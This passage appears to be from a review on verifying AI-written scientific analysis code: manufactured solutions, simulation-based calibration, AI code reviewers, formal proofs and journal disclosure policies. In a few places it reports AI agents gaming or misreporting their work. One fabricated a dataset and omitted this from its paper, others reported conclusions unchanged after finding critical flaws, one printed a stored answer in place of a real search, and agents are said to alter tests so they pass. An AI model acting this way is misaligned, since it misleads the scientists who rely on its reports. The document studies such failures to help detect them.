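With sin(π*x*), the same faulty code appears to be second-order. The second derivative of sin(π*x*) is −π² sin(π*x*), which is zero at *x* = 1. The first-order term in the slope formula, (*h*/2)*u*″(1), therefore vanishes, leaving only the smaller *h*² term.

Many people would choose sin(π*x*) because it is zero at both ends and easy to differentiate. Roy advises using smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, but making sure that no derivatives vanish. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) also calls for solutions with generally nonzero derivatives. Roy adds that no term in the equation should be so large that it hides errors in the others.

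*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a technical report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the method as able to catch any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It would expose the mistake in the earlier heat simulation, which used twice the correct value of *r* but passed a check on the total heat. Because that program solves the wrong equation, its error would level off instead of shrinking, and the observed order would fall towards zero.

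In *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Dudson, Madsen and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a large plasma simulation program. One of the program's time-stepping schemes should have been third-order accurate, but the tests showed second-order accuracy, probably because its start-up procedure used a cruder scheme for the first few steps. The tests revealed the loss of accuracy, but people had to find the cause. For this reason, Dudson and colleagues mostly tested parts of the program separately. Those tests ran in minutes on a desktop computer, whereas tests of whole models could take hours on a supercomputer.

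Manufactured solutions require more expertise than spike or shuffle tests. The tester has to know the method's expected order of accuracy, and the program has to accept an arbitrary *f* and arbitrary boundary values, which may mean changing the code. Symbolic algebra software can do the differentiation, and Dudson and colleagues considered it essential for large sets of equations. Roy notes that the method relies on smooth solutions, so how to test code for shock waves was still an open question in 2004. Even a perfect result doesn't show that the equations describe the real system, or that the steps are small enough for the simulation the scientist wants to run.

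The tester should derive *f* from the equation in the paper or the lab notebook, never from the code. If an agent misreads the equation and derives *f* from its misreading, it will still get an observed order of 2 and report success.

### Solvers written by AI

Researchers have so far published few examples of manufactured solutions used on AI-written code. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes an agent that writes equation solvers, generates manufactured solutions with the matching *f*, and measures how the error shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used the method to check the solvers that support its work on training language models. For one equation, which describes flow through porous material, the observed order was 2.00.

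*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests AI-written solvers on 645 problems by comparing their results with reference solutions, and sets targets for accuracy and speed. A scientist with a new equation has no reference solution. *AutoNumerics* (2026) instead puts the computed solution back into the equation and measures how far the two sides differ. This can miss errors at the boundary. In the rod example, the faulty program satisfies its version of the equation at every interior point, so checking only those points would not reveal the error.

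These checks vary in how independent they are of the AI's interpretation of the problem. *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which the same agent writes both the solver and its test case. Other agents then compare the code with a written description of the mathematics, which may catch some misreadings, but the check would be more independent if a person chose the test solution in advance.

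### Ranking the truth among the draws

Bayesian analyses need another kind of test, because their answer is a whole probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of an unknown quantity are plausible before seeing the data. The program combines the prior with the data to get the posterior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible afterwards. Programs usually return the posterior as a list of random draws from it.

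A scientist could simulate data from a known value and see whether the posterior covers it. But a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, and an interval that is far too wide almost never misses, so a single trial says little. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, propose a test that uses many trials:

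1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the program on the dataset and take *L* draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's rank, a whole number from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat all of this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, every rank has the same probability, 1/(*L* + 1). Among simulations that produce exactly the same dataset, the true values follow the posterior distribution by definition, and a correct program's draws follow it too. The true value and the *L* draws are therefore *L* + 1 random numbers from one distribution, and the true value is equally likely to take any place in their order.

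With 9 draws and 1,000 repetitions, each of the ten ranks should come up about 100 times. Most counts should fall between about 76 and 124 by chance alone. Larger departures indicate an error, and their pattern across the ranks suggests what kind.

| Shape of the histogram | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Highest in the middle | The posterior is too wide |
| Highest at both ends | The posterior is too narrow, or successive draws resemble each other |
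| Rising to the right | The draws are too low |
| Falling to the right | The draws are too high |

Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data consist of one measurement *y* with variance 1 around the true value. The correct posterior has mean *y*/2 and variance 1/2, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.71. A program that mistakenly uses the variance, 0.5, as the standard deviation produces a posterior that is too narrow. Its 95% interval still contains the true value 83% of the time, so a single trial would probably not expose the error. In the histogram, the lowest and highest ranks would each come up about 167 times instead of 100.

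The main drawback is computing time. If one fit takes ten minutes, 1,000 fits take about a week on a single processor, although many computers can share the work. Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations can reveal gross errors. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) places a test with one true value and the full procedure at two ends of a spectrum, so a scientist can choose something in between. Many programs also produce draws that resemble the ones just before them, and the scientist has to thin these out to avoid a false alarm.

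### Code that ignores the data

A program can pass this test without using the data. Suppose a bug makes it always return draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so it is again one of *L* + 1 random numbers from the same distribution, and the histogram is flat.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the method can detect this if the tester also ranks a quantity that depends on the data. Many researchers had believed that it never could. The paper recommends the joint likelihood, which measures how probable the whole dataset would be if a given parameter value were true. The tester calculates it for the true value and for each draw, then ranks those numbers in the same way.

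The true value produced the data, so it usually makes them more probable than a random draw from the prior does. In the example with one measurement, this happens about 70% of the time. If the draw instead comes from a program that has used the data properly, it happens 50% of the time. In an experiment by Modrák and colleagues with three observations, the extra ranking needed only a handful of simulations to expose a program that ignored the data.

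Smaller omissions are harder to find. When the program ignored one observation out of three, the test needed about 20 simulations to reveal the fault, but when it ignored one out of 20, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. Ranking only the likelihood of the missing observation revealed the fault much sooner, though a scientist would first have to suspect that observation.

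Modrák and colleagues also tested three solutions to a problem from a forum for users of Stan, a popular language for Bayesian models. One solution had an exponent that was off by one because of a slip in a page of algebra. Its results were only slightly biased and would probably have passed an informal check, but the calibration test found the error fairly quickly. In this case the joint likelihood was slow to reveal the error, while an ordinary parameter was among the fastest quantities to do so, so a tester should rank several quantities.

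A failed test shows that the simulator, the model code and the fitting method don't all match, but not which of them is wrong. A passed test shows only that they match. To avoid building the same misreading into both the simulator and the model, the scientist should decide how to simulate the data before the agent writes the model. Working out the simulation takes knowledge of probability but is often easier than writing the model. Modrák and colleagues consider the test most useful when the simulator is simple and the model is complicated.

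### Bayesian programs written by AI

Simulation-based calibration never uses the real data, so it can't show whether the model suits them. Suppose a scientist models event counts with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the real counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 40, the model will greatly understate the uncertainty. But the test simulates its data from the Poisson model, so code that correctly implements this unsuitable model will pass.

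In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested statistical checks on 200 cases in which a Bayesian program ran but was wrong for its data. Simulation-based calibration alone flagged 5% of them, no more than its rate of false alarms on correct programs. Posterior predictive checks, which simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data, flagged 56%. Combinations of checks flagged 62% to 78% without a correct program for comparison, and 88% with one.

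They also had nine AI models write programs from plain descriptions of a task. Of the programs that ran, between 15% and 47% were statistically wrong, depending on the model. The study's unit tests caught none of these, but they checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. A test with a planted answer might have caught some of them.

Such weak tests may even do harm. Xu, Zeng and colleagues asked AI models to repair programs whose faults were invisible without the data. The models fixed 36% when told only that something might be wrong, 27% when told that all the unit tests had passed, and 46% when told which feature of the data the program failed to reproduce.

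Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *AI4BayesCode*, instead compared AI-written programs with trusted ones. In their system, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 turns a description of a Bayesian model into a program assembled largely from tested parts. They tried it on 136 models, 133 of which had an existing program as a reference. The agent saw neither the reference nor the script that simulated the data. Across 100 simulated datasets per model, the draws from the new and old programs agreed closely in nearly every case.

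That success depended on automatic checks that sent faulty programs back to the agent. With these checks switched off, the agent wrote 80 programs for 16 of the models, and only 28 of the programs later passed both a review for common coding mistakes and a trial run on simulated data. Some of the other 52 may have failed because they ran poorly rather than because they gave wrong answers. Zou and colleagues warn that a program can pass every check and still contain silent errors. For analyses meant to confirm a hypothesis, they recommend further checks and, where feasible, a comparison with the same model in an established system such as Stan.

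## Using AI to check AI-written analysis code

A scientist who can't follow a script, or has no time to read it, can ask a second AI agent to review it. The agent can read every line, rerun the analysis and compare the code with the paper's description of it. Researchers have begun to measure how many errors AI reviewers catch and how often they raise false alarms.

### Reviewers that open the code

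Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had three AI agents review 82 manuscripts submitted to *Nature* and related journals. The agents could run commands and open any code supplied with the manuscripts. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' human reviews.

They judged 86% of the criticisms by the best agent, which ran GPT-5.2, to be correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper and 79% for the one they rated lowest. The agent's correct criticisms more often concerned something important. Of all its criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the top human reviewer.

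In 28 comments, the scientists praised AI reviewers for inspecting code. These inspections sometimes revealed bugs or a different method from the one in the paper. One manuscript described a way of calculating the quantum state of a solid, but its main formula and its algorithm seemed to treat electron spin differently. The code allowed both treatments, so a reader couldn't tell which one the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long. In another review, the AI reviewer ran a small copy of the authors' equation solver on a difficult case and reported that it crashed.

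These ratings measure how often a criticism was right, but not how many coding errors the reviewers missed, because nobody had a full list of the errors.

A model can also expose a human mistake by solving the problem from scratch. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that experts had already solved. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases the model had been right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

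This was problem solving rather than code review, and each problem had one answer to compare, so the experts could work out who was right. An agent that redoes an analysis can also create a disagreement by misreading the task. On one of the physics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting data from a published paper instead of the data in the request.

### How much an AI reviewer misses

To measure how many errors AI misses, researchers need code with known faults. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, mostly from AI research. In one, the paper describes scaling and shifting a signal by two calculated numbers, but the code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the mismatches.

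The models had the most trouble finding steps that the code performs but the paper never mentions. An unreported rule for excluding data would be one example. A paper can reasonably leave out some details of its code, so the model has to recognize which omissions matter. The models also did worse when the paper and code were longer. They only read the text, so a newer agent that can run the code may do better. A later analysis, *ReproBridge* (2026), used an agent to help record 238 apparent contradictions between papers and code, but nobody has checked how many are real.

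*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured missed errors and false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for single steps of research problems, and numerical tests written by scientists determined which were correct. A reviewer running GPT-5.6 Terra read 81 faulty and 150 correct programs without seeing the tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

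The lower three rows of this table apply Dong's rates to an invented set of 100 scripts, 20 of them faulty.

| | One reading | Eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs flagged | 62% | 73% |
| Correct programs flagged | 20% | 36% |
| Faulty scripts flagged, out of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Correct scripts flagged, out of 80 | 16 | 29 |
| Chance that an unflagged script is faulty | 11% | 10% |

If an AI checks a script once and finds no error, the chance that the script is faulty falls from 20% to 11%. Seven more checks catch about two more faulty scripts but also flag 13 more correct ones. Other researchers have found mistakes in the tests used to judge the scripts, so some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors that the tests missed, and some scripts that failed the tests may have been correct.

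How often the reviewer flags programs also depends heavily on its instructions. In an earlier run, Dong described the whole research problem as the task, although each program addressed only one step. The reviewer then flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that a step didn't solve the whole problem. On a separate set of general programming tasks, telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised detection of faulty programs from 30% to 61% over eight readings. It also raised the share of correct programs flagged from 16% to 37%.

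Some faults may be impossible to identify from the request alone. In the general programming tasks, reviewers from three model families never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task didn't make clear what the correct output was. Similarly, if a scientist asks only for "a smoothing window of 5", a reviewer can flag the missing unit but can't determine which unit the scientist meant.

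### The cost of a false alarm

Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed mismatches especially harmful because they create false assurance, while a person can filter out false alarms. But that person needs to understand the code. When the researchers checked some of the models' reports, they chose papers from fields they knew well because judging the reports took detailed knowledge. A scientist who asked for a review because the code was too difficult may lack that knowledge.

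The ecology student measured plant growth ten times in each of 40 plots. Suppose the student's script now correctly averages the measurements from each plot and compares 20 fertilized plots with 20 unfertilized ones. An AI reviewer objects that averaging throws away 90% of the data and recommends analysing all 400 measurements separately. Following this plausible advice would bring back the student's original mistake. But if the student learns to ignore the reviewer, they may miss a real error the next time it gives a warning.

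False alarms take less time to dismiss when they concern familiar material. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer wrongly reported that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in its climate data. The paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text, which its authors could have pointed to in a minute.

Asking a second AI reviewer may not establish whether the code is correct, because models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers, and found that both made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from human reviewers.

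A better response is to ask the reviewer for an input on which the script gives a wrong answer. The student could run both versions of the analysis on data with the fertilizer labels shuffled among whole plots. The version that treats the 400 measurements as separate would report far too many significant effects, which would show that the reviewer's advice was bad.

Dong tried something similar with 20 programs that had passed every test but that the reviewer had flagged. A model extracted the inputs mentioned in the reviewer's complaints, and Dong ran each program and a trusted solution on them. The outputs differed for two programs and agreed for nine, while the complaints about the other nine contained no valid input. The complaints therefore led to a demonstrated error in only two programs, though some of the other complaints may still be correct.

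### Rerunning the analysis and checking the data

An ordinary program can do some of this checking without AI. In a second experiment, Dong planted faults in 74 short reports of computed results. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the log did not match, and an automatic comparison caught all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, so the comparison caught none. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code.

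Simply rerunning the code exposed 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because the outputs were close to zero and the tolerance was too loose to detect the change. Rerunning the code is therefore an obvious first step in checking for fabricated results, provided the code is short enough to run again and doesn't itself contain the invented numbers.

The AI reviewer also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be correct. Dong read these complaints and found that eight were about real mistakes in how the reports had been prepared. The other four were based on wrong calculations or, in one case, a syntax error that didn't exist.

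In a third experiment, Dong planted faults in 140 small data tables. A program that checked the tables against their documentation flagged 92, the AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The AI reviewer flagged a material with a mean atomic radius of 1.6 picometres, although the radii of its three atoms differed by up to 135 picometres. The largest radius must therefore be at least 135 picometres, and the mean at least 45. But the reviewer missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a one-line program can find. The experiments used small files and planted faults, so they don't show how well either method works on a laboratory's full dataset.

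An agent can also rebuild an analysis from a paper's description, but a mismatch is then hard to interpret. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent do this for 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 individual claims. These were the causes of the 420 outright failures:

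| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 60% |
| Agent's own errors | 11% |
| Method not described precisely enough | 11% |
| Original software unavailable | 7% |
| Unknown | 6% |
| Suspected mistakes in extracting or grading the claim | 5% |

The researchers attributed none of the failures to a coding mistake in a published paper, but such mistakes may have caused some of the unexplained failures. When scientists have an agent rebuild their own analysis, they already have the right data, so a mismatch would be more informative.

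The agent also tried other reasonable methods and flagged 55 of 579 findings as seriously dependent on the choice of method. Experts reviewed ten of these warnings and found that in nine, the agent hadn't shown that a defensible alternative would change the conclusion in an important way. The tenth needed further review.

### What reviewers gain from logs and code

A reviewer that sees only the final paper may be unable to tell what an agent left out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset. It wrote in its log that this would make the work faster, but didn't mention it in the paper.

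Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw, and planted some of the flaws by hand. They gave the reviewer either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
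|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only the best results reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When the reviewer had only the paper, it flagged flawed projects barely more often than sound ones. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the reviewer always received them together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the logs contributed. The logs probably matter most for detecting selective reporting, because the code for the best result can look the same whether that result came from the first attempt or the fiftieth.

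*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in 50 research runs. An AI judge that could inspect the code, logs and data found 81% of the failures that experts had labelled, compared with 64% for a model that read only the transcript. The judge also had more detailed instructions, so the extra files may not explain the whole gap.

In 72% of 800 runs, this judge marked the code as different from the method in the report. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. A scientist who asks an agent to check its own work should therefore read that review as well as the final report.

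Reading the code without a record of what ran can also mislead a reviewer. In one of these runs, the agent had to search for a good way to protect a quantum computer from errors. Its program included code for a real search, but by default the program skipped that code and printed a stored answer.

### What a machine-checked proof can certify

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose, and an AI reviewer can miss a fault however often it reads the code. The programmer first writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so the scientist doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

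For the smoothing script, the specification might state that, away from the ends of the recording, each output *y*ᵢ is the average of the *w* measurements centred on position *i*:

*y*ᵢ = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ, where *j* runs over those *w* positions.

A valid proof would rule out a missing measurement or a wrong divisor for every recording. But if the specification sets *w* = 5 when the scientist meant 5 milliseconds, the checker will accept a proof that the wrong program is correct. If the specification instead defines *w* as 0.005 times the recording speed, then *w* is 100 at 20,000 measurements a second, and the program that averages 5 measurements can't pass because it doesn't meet the specification.

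The scientist still has to read the specification, though it may be much shorter than the code. No proof about the program can show that the recording speed in the file is right, that 5 milliseconds suits cells that fire in bursts, or that ten measurements from one plot are independent, because these are facts about the experiment. The guarantee also depends on the proof's assumptions. A proof about exact numbers doesn't cover rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and a proof about one function doesn't cover faults in the software that function relies on.

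AI may make such proofs easier to write. Chandra and colleagues cite AI solutions to famous mathematical problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI released a formal proof. For an analysis script, proving a few limited properties may be more practical than specifying the whole program. For example, a proof could show that merging two tables never drops a patient, or that the script stops when a data file fails to load instead of continuing with invented values.

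## What researchers should disclose and preserve when AI writes the analysis

Other scientists can repeat a known-answer test or ask an AI reviewer to read the code only if the researchers kept and shared it. When an AI coding assistant wrote the code, the researchers also have to decide whether to keep their prompts and the assistant's execution log, and what to tell readers about the assistant.

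### Rerunning the code and rerunning the prompt

To reproduce a published number, another scientist needs the data, the code and the versions of the software that ran it. For example, version 3.6.0 of the statistical language R, released in 2019, changed how R draws random samples. A script that picks 100 patients at random can therefore pick different ones before and after that change, even with the same random seed (the number that fixes where the random draws start). The scientist doesn't need the AI model that wrote the script, because the script still runs after the company has withdrawn the model.

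Giving a model the same prompt again is a weaker test, and it produces a new script. Because runs vary, a different result doesn't show that the published number is wrong, and a matching result may repeat the original misreading.

If a model's judgements are part of the data, researchers should save those judgements as well as the code. Suppose a researcher has a model label 2,000 newspaper articles about vaccines as positive or negative, and a script plots the share of negative ones by year. Others can rerun the script only if the researcher saved the labels. The researcher should also save the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model. Another scientist can then read and label 200 of the articles, chosen at random, and compare those labels with the model's. If the model got 20 of those 200 labels wrong, its error rate on the whole collection is probably between 7% and 15%.

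A coding agent can also make a judgement in an ordinary script without explaining it. Suppose it looks at plots of the nerve-cell recordings, decides that three are too noisy, and adds a line that drops cells 7, 12 and 31. The script gives the same result every time, but a reader can't tell why those cells are missing, and the reason may be recorded only in the agent's log. The scientist should either replace the line with a stated rule, such as a maximum noise level, or save the agent's reasons with the code.

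### What journals require in 2026

Some journals already require most of what is needed to reproduce an analysis, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, which doesn't mention AI, requires data and code before a paper is accepted. The code must include the programs that clean the raw data, and a document must list software versions and explain how to run everything. The association's data editor assesses compliance, partly by running reproducibility checks.

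Since January 2026, PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* policy has required authors to publish their analysis code, along with the versions of any packages it needs. Peer reviewers can choose whether to examine the code, so publication doesn't mean anyone has checked it.

Rules about AI are separate, and most require only a statement. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026*, a tracker from a company that sells manuscript checks, found in October that 44 of 49 policies require authors to disclose AI use. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, asks authors to state which tool they used and for what purpose. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* tells authors who write or edit research code with AI to declare this in detail in the Methods section. It also holds AI-written code to the same standards of validity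 and reproducibility as any other code. Elsevier also suggests saving prompts and logs, but that advice is about preparing the manuscript.

Three policies show how much the required statements differ. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, set out the rules of the American Journal of Political Science, which they edit. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) publishes short papers about research software. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* applies to all PLOS journals.

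| | American Journal of Political Science | JOSS | PLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Name, provider and version | Name and version | Name |
| Use | Specific tasks, such as generating analysis code | Where authors used it and what kind of help it gave | How authors used it and what it affected |
| Checking | How much people reviewed the output, and who did so | Confirmation that people reviewed, modified and validated all of it | How authors evaluated whether the output was valid |
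| Prompts | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Execution logs | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The PLOS question about checking is the most useful for verification, because a good answer has to describe a check that readers can judge. Authors can give JOSS the confirmation it requires without describing any check. But JOSS requires every paper to state whether its authors used AI, so readers don't have to guess what a missing disclosure means.

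The political science journal rejects generic labels such as "ChatGPT". The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy*, an undated page with different wording, asks for the version and dates of use only when available.

The American Physical Society goes further, requiring authors in its journals to disclose the instructions they gave the AI, along with the tool's name and version and the kind of help it provided, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*.

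Publishers also disagree about which uses are risky. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI use into green, amber and red levels. Recommending a statistical test is amber, which requires human oversight and disclosure. Data cleaning is green, the level for uses that don't influence scientific judgement, for which the framework only encourages disclosure. This underrates data cleaning, which strongly affected the results in both the Canadian appointments study and the World Bank recruitment experiment.

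### What researchers release and disclose

Publishing code is more common than publishing a record of how it ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI systems that carry out some or all of a research project. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. These systems were built to do research, mostly in AI itself, and scientists who use an assistant for one paper may share less.

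Disclosure is common at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 40% of papers accepted at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025. They found them in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for 2026. The two uses that authors disclosed most often were editing code and polishing text. But in 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones, authors didn't say they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

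Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who on average considered disclosure more necessary for cleaning a dataset than for writing or editing code. This is hard to reconcile with Springer Nature's green label.

Disclosure is much rarer in engineering journals. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found a statement of AI use of any kind in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. The 2025 share was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and 1.3% across the other publishers, including zero at two chemistry publishers. The figures therefore largely reflect which publishers ask for a declaration.

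None of these counts measures what share of papers with AI-written code disclose it, because nobody knows which of the papers without a disclosure contain such code. The share is probably low in most fields, given how many scientists report programming with AI.

### Two sets of ten rules

Two guides give scientists more practical advice than the journals do. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is for people whose software will run more than once, and it explicitly excludes one-off scripts. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) is for environmental scientists, including those who analyse data. Both groups of authors drew the rules from their own experience, and neither tested whether scientists who follow them make fewer errors. The last column of this table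 compares the advice with research by others.

| Advice | Bridgeford and colleagues | King and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the field and think the problem through first | Rules 1, 2, 4 | Rule 1 | Weak: a few observed cases |
| Choose a suitable tool and give it the background it needs | Rules 3, 5 | Rules 2, 3 | Mixed: extra scientific background didn't reliably help agents repair code |
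| Write tests before the code, and ask AI for cases you missed | Rules 6, 7 | None | Some, from AI-written tests |
| Watch the AI's progress and restart long or confused conversations | Rules 5, 8 | Rule 6 | Studies of models, not of scientists |
| Check the result, whatever the AI claims | Rule 9 | Rule 7 | Strong evidence that false claims of success occur |
| Make small changes, each with a clear aim | Rule 10 | None | Experience |
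| Limit the agent's access and protect private data | Access only, in the discussion | Rules 4, 5 | Known security risks |
| Record decisions outside the chat | None | Rule 8 | No direct test |
| Use AI to tidy and annotate code | None | Rule 9 | Experience |
| Concentrate on methods and research design as AI takes over coding | None | Rule 10 | A prediction |

The advice to write tests first has the most direct support, because AI models caught more faults when they wrote the tests without seeing the code. Bridgeford and colleagues also warn that agents may change a test to make it pass, or insert made-up data.

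King and colleagues go beyond the evidence in suggesting that researchers write code with one model and review it with another. They call this an independent check, but the two models may share errors.

According to Rule 8 of the environmental guide, the reasons for an analysis may exist only in a chat history that someone later loses. Scientists should record important decisions in comments, a README file or a log under version control. They should also keep the AI's instruction files and any chat containing information that appears nowhere else. The team that built the guide's main example, an index of resilience to wildfire, recorded each analytical decision and its justification on the website that hosted its code, so a reader can follow the decisions without reading any chats.

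### Objections to disclosure

A scientist could truthfully disclose that Claude wrote the script and that all the authors reviewed it, even though the script uses the wrong smoothing window. Bridgeford and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't reduce the scientist's responsibility, and write that "AI wrote it" is no defence for incorrect results. But if the disclosure describes a specific check, readers can see what that check could have missed. They can also run another one if the code is shared. As AI assistance becomes normal, readers will learn less from being told only that a paper used it, but a description of the checks will remain useful.

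It is also hard to say when code counts as AI-written. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) strongly recommends disclosing AI-generated code, but notes that code written by an AI and edited by an author may be hard to distinguish from code written by an author and edited by an AI. Authors can avoid the problem by describing how they checked all the code that produced the results, whoever wrote it.

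Complete logs are a greater burden because some run to thousands of steps, and few readers will work through them. But having both the logs and the code helps AI reviewers find flaws, and an investigator with a specific question can search a log for a number or file name.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a log may contain patients' records, passwords or a colleague's unpublished ideas. King and colleagues point out that AI companies may keep prompts from consumer accounts and use them for training, and that courts can demand them. Scientists can reduce the risk by developing the code on simulated data, then running it on the real data where the AI has no access.

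Journals could also treat logs as the American Economic Association treats confidential data. It requires authors who can't publish their data to publish the code, preserve the data for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone attempting a replication. Similarly, researchers could publish a short record of decisions and keep the full log for an editor who has a reason to ask.

Authors may fear that disclosure will count against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment in which readers gave abstracts labelled as fully AI-written the lowest ratings for quality and trust. Abstracts written by people and edited by AI got the highest ratings for clarity. Disclosure increased trust overall. Nobody has shown that reviewers respond to AI-written code in the same way.

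Requiring all authors to say whether they used AI, as JOSS does, makes honest authors stand out less. Penalties for hiding AI use also give authors a reason to disclose it. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* warns that the society may retract an article if it later discovers undisclosed use. An author who lies may still escape detection, particularly if nobody asks for the log.

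### A disclosure for one script

A useful disclosure can fit in a paragraph. This one, with invented details, is for the script that counts nerve pulses:

> Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), wrote `count_events.py` on 9 and 10 November 2026. Our written specification set the 5-millisecond smoothing window, the threshold and the rule for merging events. We chose which cells to exclude before the agent saw the data. One author (R.M.) read the whole script and worked out the expected results of three tests before running them. The first version failed one test because it averaged over 5 measurements instead of 5 milliseconds. We corrected this, and the final version passed all three. R.M. also compared the counted events with the raw recordings of 10 randomly chosen cells, without knowing which had received the drug, and found 4 errors among 612 events. Our public repository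 contains the data, script, tests, specification, prompts and software versions (Python 3.13, NumPy 2.3). We have kept the agent's full log and will show it to editors on request. We take responsibility for the analysis.
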